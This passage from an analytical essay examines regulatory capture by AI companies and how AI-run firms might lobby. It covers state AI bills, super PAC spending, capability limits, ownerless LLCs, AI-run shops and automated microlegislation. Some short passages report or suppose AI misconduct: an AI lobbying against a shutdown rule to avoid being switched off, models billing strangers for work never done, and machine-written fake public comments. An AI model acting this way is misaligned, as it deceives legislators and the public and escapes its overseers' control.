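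The interviews are useful evidence of what well-placed people had noticed, because so much lobbying is private, but they can't establish which channels changed policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they left out anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also showed the experts a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most, which may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

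Birhane and colleagues used news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and recorded 249 instances of them in 100 articles. The most common mechanisms involved shaping public debate or evading and contesting existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15.

Those totals depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. Researchers had collected 25 of them for their relevance to AI regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team found lobbying in 40% of the first group but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. Reporters write about events, and most lobbying isn't an event, so the Reuters figure isn't good evidence that AI companies rarely lobby.

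The coding was also difficult. Two people read each article independently, and they picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and left out any mechanism they couldn't agree on, but another pair of readers might well have agreed on different ones.

More seriously, an "instance" need not involve any change in policy. A company that ignored a privacy law would count even if the law stayed the same and regulators later enforced it. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture without further evidence, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs. Their list also omits supporting a strict law to burden rivals, so they could hardly have found evidence for Sacks's charge.

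### How three state bills changed

The history of particular bills is more informative. Legislators or governors weakened three prominent bills on the largest AI models before they reached their final form:

| Bill | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | A new state division to oversee developers, and fines even before a model caused harm | No such division, and fines only after harm or an imminent threat |
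| SB 53, California, 2025 | Independent audits from 2030 | No required audits |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The companies' positions are clearest for SB 1047, which would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. It objected to the new regulatory division the bill would create and to enforcement before any harm had occurred. In August legislators made several of the changes it wanted, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in September.

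SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it already left out most start-ups, and Anthropic's main requests would have lightened its own duties. The company therefore doesn't seem to have been trying to make the law as burdensome as possible for others. But it could have wanted rules that were lighter than the bill's and still stricter than its competitors wanted.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the lower fines after technology companies had lobbied against the bill. The revision also limited the main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million, which protects newcomers. No company draft is public to compare with the final text, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the industry. Still, all three bills changed in ways that a company seeking weak rules would want, and none changed in ways that would burden small rivals. On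 this evidence, the accusation that AI companies weaken regulation is better supported than the accusation that they use it to keep out rivals.

### A smaller company in Europe

Strict rules might be expected to keep out a company like Mistral, a French start-up known for open-weight models, and it lobbied for weaker ones. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, had criticized the technology industry before he helped found Mistral. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Another said that companies had tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and raise the computing-power threshold for the strictest rules.

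In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral's side won part of what it wanted in the final Act. The Act keeps binding rules but excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, unless their models are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

The case makes it harder to choose between the two accusations. A rule can be a real burden on a small company, and that company's complaint can also help much larger companies that want the rule gone. Legislators can relieve the burden without helping the larger companies by exempting small developers and leaving the rule unchanged for everyone else.

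Companies had another opportunity to influence the rules when the EU wrote a code of practice explaining how developers could comply with the Act. Birhane and colleagues, citing an article by critics of the code, report that successive drafts weakened it until protections for human rights became optional. Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the finished code in 2025, but Meta refused. If large companies had designed the code to keep out smaller ones, it would be odd for Mistral, a smaller company, to sign it and for Meta, a large one, to refuse.

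### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million of it in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. These totals don't show what the clients asked for.

Election spending reveals more, because the industry has divided into two camps. Each has a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes them:

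| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Major backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna | Anthropic |
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

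Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost the Democratic primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future, which disliked the act, defeated Bores without electing an opponent of such laws.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, but most of it had little chance of changing who won in November. The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges breaks disclosure rules.

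Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. According to Stan, its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

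Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against a Colorado congressman who lost his seat, but $960,000 in a primary for an Alabama candidate who went on to lose. White found that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. That record mainly reflects crypto money, though, since the crypto industry spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone.

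In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Olson had expected industries to do badly on questions that divide the country, and AI had become such a question by November 2026.

The split between the networks is evidence against any claim about what "the AI industry" wants. Leading the Future's aims fit the accusation that companies want weak rules. Anthropic's spending is harder to classify because it supported a legislator who wrote a law that applies to Anthropic. The company may sincerely believe in the law, want OpenAI to be bound by it too, or see value in a reputation for caution.

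### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future's main legislative goal is federal pre-emption of state AI laws. In 2025 supporters of pre-emption attached a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation to a budget bill, much as congressional leaders had attached Citigroup's provision to a spending bill. This time the Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

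The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since then. Its argument is the title of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress can clearly pre-empt state law by statute, so the contest in Congress matters more.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that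 House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, despite Trahan's involvement, and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

A company's reaction to this exchange would be good evidence of what it wants. The freeze would help every developer, while the audits would burden only the four largest. A company that supported the freeze but lobbied to remove the audits would be seeking weak rules. One that wanted to keep out rivals would ask Congress to extend the audits to smaller developers.

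In November 2026 Leading the Future was still campaigning for a single national set of rules. This has probably become harder, because Democrats won control of Congress that month (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Pre-emption of state laws could still pass as part of a compromise that includes stronger federal rules. Whether it served the public interest would depend on what those rules required and whether states could go further.

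### Who chooses the yardstick?

Late in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a way to measure and limit the capability of AI models, including their own. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, it is

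perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*,

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

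Under Pachocki's proposal, AI companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On November 30, Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

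Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called perplexity an excellent research tool but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Companies measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

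A limit based on perplexity alone would be easy to get around. If it barred any model with a perplexity below 4, a company could stop the first stage of training at 4.1 and use the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning. The model would comply and might still become much more capable. Kaplan's caution deserves some trust because Anthropic could have used the same loophole.

Wei and colleagues described the choice of metrics as a form of agenda-setting. One of their interviewees, the former congressional staffer, compared arguing with companies over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic fits that description, because the companies were debating which of their internal numbers should determine when they had to slow down, and few outsiders had the data to join in.

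The proposals may still be sincere. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage and called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. Companies also know more than anyone about how their models improve, so a regulator that refused to listen to them would probably choose a worse measure.

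The proposal doesn't look much like an attempt to keep out rivals. Limits on the most capable models would bind the leaders first, and smaller developers could catch up while the leaders waited. The leaders might still benefit from an agreement not to race one another. The proposal fits better with a preference for weak law, because voluntary limits could convince legislators that binding ones are unnecessary. Brockman proposed limits on AI in the same month that the network he helps fund was campaigning for light regulation. He may see no conflict, since a company can usually change its own promise more easily than a law.

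Outsiders would also need to check the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company.

An assessment from November 2026 shows the limits of such access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could help other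 developers move faster. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave legislators unable to check most of the evidence.

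## Which channels of influence would firms run by AI strengthen?

People still make the main decisions at OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies in these disputes. An AI-run firm would gain most in the reading, analysis and writing that lobbying involves. Bills, statutes and proposed rules are public, but the cost of skilled labour is the main reason companies don't study them all.

### Could a company legally run without people?

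A person can already own an ordinary company and leave its management to AI systems. Arbel (2026) proposes a legal form for this, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run, so that the law could trace an AI's actions to an owner. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that without such a form, it could be hard to hold a founder liable for what a company's AI agents do.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, goes further and argues that a company could operate with no human owner at all. The method relies on the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners, called members, have great freedom to write its rules in an operating agreement. It has four steps:

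1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC could then own property and sign contracts with no person governing it. It would still have to obey the law, and a state could still try to dissolve it.

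In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Scherer (2018) objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. Bayern replies that the founder could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then leave both, so that each still had a member but no person belonged to either. The method would also need to work in only one state, because other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the state where it was formed. Bayern's reply is a good one on the wording of the statutes, but it also relies on a prediction about how judges would treat a real company of this kind, which could be wrong.

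In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that the method would work but considers it dangerous, mainly because the police cannot arrest software. LoPucki argues that a company without human controllers would have the same rights as any other company, including the rights to free speech and to spend money on political campaigns. Bayern treats constitutional rights as a separate question. If LoPucki is right, an ownerless company could lobby on its own behalf. Banning such companies would be difficult because states compete for company registrations and mostly don't know who controls the companies they register.

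No AI had legal personhood as of November 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), although Wyoming has let organisations that run on software rules register as LLCs since 2021. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws denying AI personhood. Those laws may not affect Bayern's method, in which the legal person is the LLC, not the software. But an Ohio bill, as introduced, would bar AI from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission.

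### Shops run by AI

The closest experiments to a firm run by AI are small. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, leased a shop in San Francisco, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shop had made sales but no profit by August 2026. A visitor in September found no customers, according to *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026).

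Luna, an AI manager, is less independent than Andon Labs' co-founder suggests in describing the lab's businesses as having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and it recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to look the policy up. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab is also the staff's legal employer.

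Andon Labs also put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a Stockholm café. In its first month or so, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of workers and sometimes failed to order bread. It handled paperwork better, securing permits for outdoor seating. The start-up Skyfall AI has a more ambitious plan, to buy an existing company and give an AI the authority to double its revenue, according to *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (PYMNTS, 2026).

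An AI's failure at running a café is weak evidence about how well it would lobby, because lobbying involves more work with documents and less with physical goods. A company could also hand its lobbying to AI while people run everything else. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar 2025) distinguishes task autonomy, the ability to complete an assigned task without supervision, from role autonomy, which includes choosing the tasks. An AI with task autonomy could write a company's comment on a proposed rule, but it would need role autonomy to decide which rules the company should fight. Most of the savings described below require only task autonomy.

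### Reading and writing at scale

American legislators introduce more than 100,000 bills a year, judging by the nearly one million in the 2019 investigation of model bills. If an analyst takes ten minutes to decide whether a bill matters to a company, checking 100,000 takes about 16,700 hours, or a year of full-time work for eight people. A large bank can afford that, and smaller companies can share the cost through a trade group. But few companies would pay eight people to look for bills worth a few hundred thousand dollars to them.

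*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 could do this work. The model read a summary of a bill in Congress and a description of a company's business, then judged whether the bill was relevant to the company. It was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, only slightly better than answering "no" every time, which would have been right in 70.9% because most of the bills were irrelevant. But the version released just before it had scored only 52.2%. GPT-3.5 is now four years old, and current models can read a bill's full text alongside a company's internal accounts.

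AI would change drafting less for a company that needs only one bill, as Citigroup and Amazon did, than for one that wants a version for every state. A few lawyers can write a single bill, but fifty versions take much more work, because each must fit that state's existing definitions and be revised whenever a committee amends it. AI can write and keep revising all fifty for little more than the cost of one. It can also word each version differently, so software that looks for copied text would find little.

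Expert time also limits how much a company can submit on a proposed rule. With AI, 10,000 pages of plausible technical criticism could cost very little to produce, while the agency would still have to consider every significant point. This would make information capture easier unless the agency also used AI to sort the comments. Companies could also use AI to fake public support. A 2019 study by Max Weiss, cited by Nay, found that people could not distinguish machine-written comments on a federal website from human ones.

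Working in many states at once currently takes an organisation like ALEC or the State Privacy and Security Coalition. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that AI mainly offers scale to lobbyists, most of whom concentrate on Congress or a single state. An AI system could follow the same bill in 50 legislatures, identify which argument had worked in Utah and suggest it in Montana the same day. Opponents could use the same kind of system, which might have alerted Montana's legislators that the lobbyist urging them to abandon Connecticut's privacy model was about to support that model in Maryland.

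### Small changes worth a lot of money

AI might make the biggest difference in searching the law for profitable changes, since nobody can search all of it by hand. The political scientist Amy McKay coined the term "microlegislation" for small, easily overlooked changes to legal text that are worth a great deal to a narrow interest. According to Schneier and Sanders, McKay studied 564 amendments to the 2009 health care bill known as Obamacare that a Senate committee considered, along with the positions of 866 lobbying groups. Some of the groups' comments became amendments directly, and those amendments were more likely to pass if the groups had given money to senators on the committee.

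Suppose a state offers a tax credit for home batteries "manufactured" in the state. A company that imports battery cells and puts them into cases there doesn't qualify. If an amendment changes "manufactured" to "assembled", the company gains $1 million. A busy legislator might mistake the change for a stylistic edit.

Schneier and Sanders divide the automated search for such changes into three steps:

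1. Write many small changes to a bill or law, and predict whether a human reader would notice that each one matters.
2. Estimate how much each change would be worth to the company.
3. Work out which legislators and allies to approach, and how.

They thought existing tools could tackle all three, which was too optimistic in 2023. Current models can do the first. One model can write thousands of variations on a sentence while another, prompted to act as a legislator's aide, describes what each one appears to do.

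How hard the second step is depends on the provision. Valuing the word "assembled" requires little more than the battery company's sales figures, which an AI-run firm would already have. Valuing a change in liability law also requires predicting what courts and competitors will do, and models have no reliable way to check those predictions in advance.

The third step is the least certain. A model can learn from public votes and donations, but much persuasion happens in private, so the model's data would be incomplete. Schneier and Sanders themselves called full-scale use of AI to guide lobbying strategy "theoretical, but plausible", and thought people would still have to supply the personal contacts and money.

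A provision's purpose can be hard to see even when its wording is plain. In 2013 a Massachusetts bill would have restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked it, but according to Schneier and Sanders, Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. An AI system that looked for ways to profit from causes that others support on principle would find many, and some of the resulting laws might be good.

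### When is a provision worth seeking?

A company that cares only about profit will seek a provision when

*p* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is how much lobbying raises the chance of success, *V* is the provision's value to the company and *C* is the cost of lobbying for it. The numbers that follow are invented to show how this works. They are not estimates.

Say the battery company's lobbying gives it a 10% chance of winning its $1 million provision. The attempt is worth $100,000 on average, so the company won't spend $300,000 on it. If AI cuts the cost to $30,000, the company will go ahead. At those odds, the cut lowers the break-even value of a provision from $3 million to $300,000.

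This assumes that the chance of success stays at 10%, but it may fall, because legislators' attention doesn't grow when lobbying gets cheaper. Suppose a legislature will accept only ten of these $1 million provisions a year. If 100 companies ask, each has a 10% chance and expects to come out $70,000 ahead, so more companies will ask. Once about 330 have asked, the chance falls to 3% and an attempt is worth only the $30,000 it costs. The legislature still passes ten provisions, but the companies have together spent about $10 million to win $10 million, so Tullock's point about wasted resources applies even when each attempt is cheap.

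However, scarce attention also makes microlegislation easier to pass. A new bill needs a sponsor who will spend months on it, but a one-word amendment to a thousand-page budget may pass because nobody has time to think about it. The limit of ten provisions a year is therefore more plausible for whole bills than for one-word amendments.

Consumer groups' costs would fall too. If a group uses AI to spot the word "assembled" and its objections cut the company's chance of success to 2%, the attempt has an expected value of $20,000 and the company should drop it. Nay suggests that cheaper lobbying could help nonprofits and individual citizens more than well-funded organisations. Legislators could also use AI to draft bills and check amendments, and would then depend less on lobbyists for free labour.

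Lazar and Cuéllar describe a similar balance in elections, where one side soon adopts any tool that has helped the other. But a small provision may have no opponent, while a candidate nearly always does. If a provision costs ten million taxpayers a total of $1 million, each loses an average of ten cents. Even if the software costs nothing, someone has to run it, read the warning and persuade a legislator to act.

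If analysis were cheap, firms would probably request many more small, narrow provisions. How many became law would depend largely on whether anyone checked them, which is a reason to worry more about amendments and riders than about whole bills like Amazon's.

### Profit or something else?

If a firm's AI pursues profit for the owners, theories of regulatory capture apply with little change, because the company still has the same goal and can search more thoroughly for ways to achieve it. An AI pursuing its own aims might use the company's money to seek laws that don't benefit the owners.

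It could be hard to tell whether an AI-run company is lobbying for its owners or for the AI itself. An AI-run water company might oppose a rule like the shutdown requirement that Montana dropped because complying is expensive for its owners. It might also oppose the rule because the AI is trying to avoid being shut off, even if complying cost nothing. The proposed amendment could be identical in both cases. Better evidence of the motive would be a pattern of requests that cost the owners money, or the AI's own records of why it made them.

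Bad behaviour alone doesn't show that an AI has aims of its own. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing, and one had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The billing was dishonest, but the models were pursuing the goal they had been given. An AI lobbyist that behaved the same way could give legislators false information without having aims of its own.

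Nay worries more about a slow drift in policy that nobody intends. In the 2023 test, GPT-3.5 wrote a letter for the drug company Alkermes supporting a bill that would make the government negotiate drug prices. The model proposed changes that would favour Alkermes, such as counting research costs when setting prices, only after Nay told it that companies generally seek profit and dislike regulation, and that it should hide the company's motive. The first letter didn't serve the company's profit or, as far as anyone can tell, any aim of the model's. If thousands of companies used one model with little supervision, its default positions could reach legislators thousands of times and look like agreement among the companies.

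A company with no members has no owner to enrich, so its aims would come from the founder's instructions or from the software. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects that some people would deliberately give up ownership of profitable software to avoid tax. Fagan proposes that where nobody can trace the owner, the first party to take control of the software should own it and pay the tax. The law would then again have someone to hold responsible.

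### Would lawmakers still need citizens?

AI could cause a larger change by altering what governments need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, do the work that keeps the economy and the state running, and staff the army and the police. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

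If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI companies' profits could replace taxes on wages, and governments would have less to lose by neglecting citizens. Companies would also have more money to spend seeking laws that let them replace more workers. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend, draft and interpret legislation until people could no longer follow it. All of this could happen with each company and government adopting AI for ordinary reasons, even if no AI seized power or disobeyed its instructions.

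Peltzman's model shows how this could affect regulation. In the earlier numerical example, the politician set the price at $40. If consumers mattered half as much to the politician, the price would be $50, closer to the monopoly price of $60, even if the industry lobbied no harder.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let governments, markets and culture restrain one another can also spread harm. A government can regulate companies that harm people, but tobacco companies used their money to influence both policy and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also think some remedies would create new problems. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would no longer depend on people, but they would depend on it.

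The argument gives too little weight to voting. Politicians need votes from people who pay little tax, and they court pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while the real decisions moved elsewhere. That is possible, but AI money did badly in the 2026 elections, which suggests that this had not happened yet.

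People might also own the AI companies. Governments would then still depend on people for revenue, but on a few shareholders instead of millions of workers. By Olson's argument, a group that small could organise easily. This could produce severe capture even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted.

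## Which channels of influence still need people?

An AI-run firm might be able to identify every profitable amendment and still need to get an official's attention. Companies now get that attention largely through people, such as donors, acquaintances in the industry, and lobbyists who used to work for the official. Researchers have measured the value of some of these ties fairly well, although nearly all the evidence is American and most of it predates modern AI.

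### When a lobbyist's old boss leaves office

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the industries those posts oversee. Lobbyists with federal government experience brought in 56% of American lobbying firms' revenue between 1998 and 2008. Clients may have been paying for these lobbyists' contacts or for their ability. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by tracking lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator retires, a former aide keeps the same skills but loses much of the value of that connection.

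In simplified form, their model was

ln(revenue) = lobbyist's usual level + *β* × *P* + other factors.

*P* is the number of serving politicians the lobbyist used to work for, and *β* is the value of having one more. Because each lobbyist has a separate usual level, the model compares each lobbyist's revenue with their own revenue at other times. The other factors include changes that affected everyone connected to the same party and chamber, which keeps the effect of a party losing power out of *β*.

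Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when the senator they had worked for left office, or about $182,000 a year for the median former aide. Revenue had been steady beforehand, dropped within six months, and was still about 20% lower three years later. They found no statistically significant effect across the House as a whole, but the drop was larger in both chambers when the politician had more power. Revenue fell by 36% when the senator had served on the Finance Committee, and by 35% when a representative had served on the Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes in the House.

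These numbers show what clients paid for but not whether they got it, and a company might overpay for a famous name. But clients probably wouldn't have left so quickly if they had been buying only knowledge of how Congress works.

### Contacts and expertise

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign, and as a specialist if at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work, by value, was on the same issue every year. The measure of connections is crude and misses many close ties. Of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 38.6% had donated to the relative.

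When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to take up defence too. They shared between 17% and 77% more new issues with the politician than the average lobbyist did, depending on which controls were used. Lobbyists who mainly sell expertise would be expected to stay with one subject.

Clients also paid more for contacts than for expertise. A lobbyist with a relevant connection added 8% to 10% to the price of a lobbying contract, while a relevant specialist added 3% to 5%. On an average contract of $63,200 per reporting period, the connection added about $5,000 to $6,300 and the specialist about $1,900 to $3,200. Bertrand and colleagues found no premium for specialists when they estimated what individual lobbyists added as they moved between teams. When spending on an issue surged, most of the newcomers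 were non-specialists, which suggests that expertise was fairly easy to acquire or borrow.

Expertise still mattered somewhat. Among people connected to a politician, about 26% of specialists belonged to the other party, compared with about 17% of non-specialists. Politicians seem more willing to hear from an opponent who knows the subject.

In 2006 John Boehner, a Republican congressman who later became Speaker, said members relied on old acquaintances because many of the lobbyists who came to their offices were "complete mysteries to us". Without a long relationship, he said, members could not tell the honest ones from the rest. AI makes expertise cheaper, but it doesn't give a lobbyist that relationship, which was already harder to buy than expertise.

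Field experiments support this. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four experiments with three working lobbyists in two state legislatures, and finds no evidence that a lobbyist's expertise changed legislators' positions, measured by the bills they co-sponsored and what they posted on social media. In another experiment, reported in *Social Lobbying* (Grose and colleagues, 2022), a lobbying firm met randomly chosen legislators outside their offices, and those legislators publicly supported its client's policy more often. According to *The Limits of Lobbying*, lobbying a legislator's staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building. One of the dinner experiment's researchers is a partner in a lobbying firm, which has an interest in showing that lobbying works.

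Free drafting can still be useful despite these results, since it helps legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, as Hall and Deardorff argued. An AI-run firm could supply drafts to a willing legislator, but it would have more trouble with one who had never heard of it.

### Donors and meetings

Donations can also help a stranger get a meeting. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked to meet with 191 House members about a bill to ban a chemical. The members all belonged to the same party and had not yet co-sponsored the bill. All the planned visitors had donated to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, sorted the offices into groups of three similar ones. In each group, one randomly chosen office received an email describing the visitors as donors, and the other two received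 the same email except that it described them as constituents.

| Who agreed to meet the group | Offices told "donors" | Offices told "constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| The member or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including those two | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The donors met more important people, but they did not get more meetings. The top row represents only about eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence was weaker for meetings with members of Congress themselves, where a result like this would arise by chance 7% of the time.

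The emails didn't say that the visitors had given money to the member they wanted to see, so a general reputation for donating was apparently enough to get better access. Kalla and Broockman could not tell whether that access changed policy. Only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups. That result fits the earlier research that Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed, in which donations rarely seemed to change votes.

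The donors in the CREDO experiment were also voters in the member's district. An AI-run firm would have money but no vote, and the experiment didn't test how offices treat donors who can't vote.

### How regulators come to think like an industry

An official can side with an industry without wanting a job or a donation. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, uses the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through shared and mostly unspoken assumptions about the world. The regulator sincerely believes that a policy is good for the public, but has formed that belief partly because of who was arguing for it. Kwak describes three ways this can happen:

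- **Identity.** Regulators trust people they see as part of their own group. When staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, an executive mistook someone else in the room for one of them. "No, I'm one of you," the person said. The speaker worked for the agency that regulated the institution.
- **Status.** Regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they look up to. Before the 2008 crisis, bankers had wealth and glamour, and prominent economists supported their theories. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics of a new risk model could still see who endorsed it.
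- **Relationships.** It is harder to rule against people you see regularly. In 2011 the chairman of the US derivatives regulator estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90% of 475 recent meetings.

Much of the support for this theory comes from laboratory experiments on people who were not regulators. In one, players offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had in effect assigned the label at random. Regulators probably have similar weaknesses, but the experiments don't show how often those weaknesses decide a rule. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that regulatory decisions have too many causes to isolate this one, and that nobody has good data on things like whose children go to school together.

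Cultural capture can also fail Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because an industry may never have set out to befriend its regulators and its view of the public interest may be plausible. Kwak accepts this and treats cultural capture as one way capture can happen.

### Could an AI system do the same?

Status seems the easiest of Kwak's three mechanisms for an AI system to use. Financial regulators accepted models they might not have understood, and they could defer in the same way to an AI that had often been right. Identity would be harder, since an AI has never been a colleague of anyone at the agency. Relationships are difficult to judge, because an AI could talk to agency staff every day, but the pressure Kwak describes comes from caring what the other person thinks of them.

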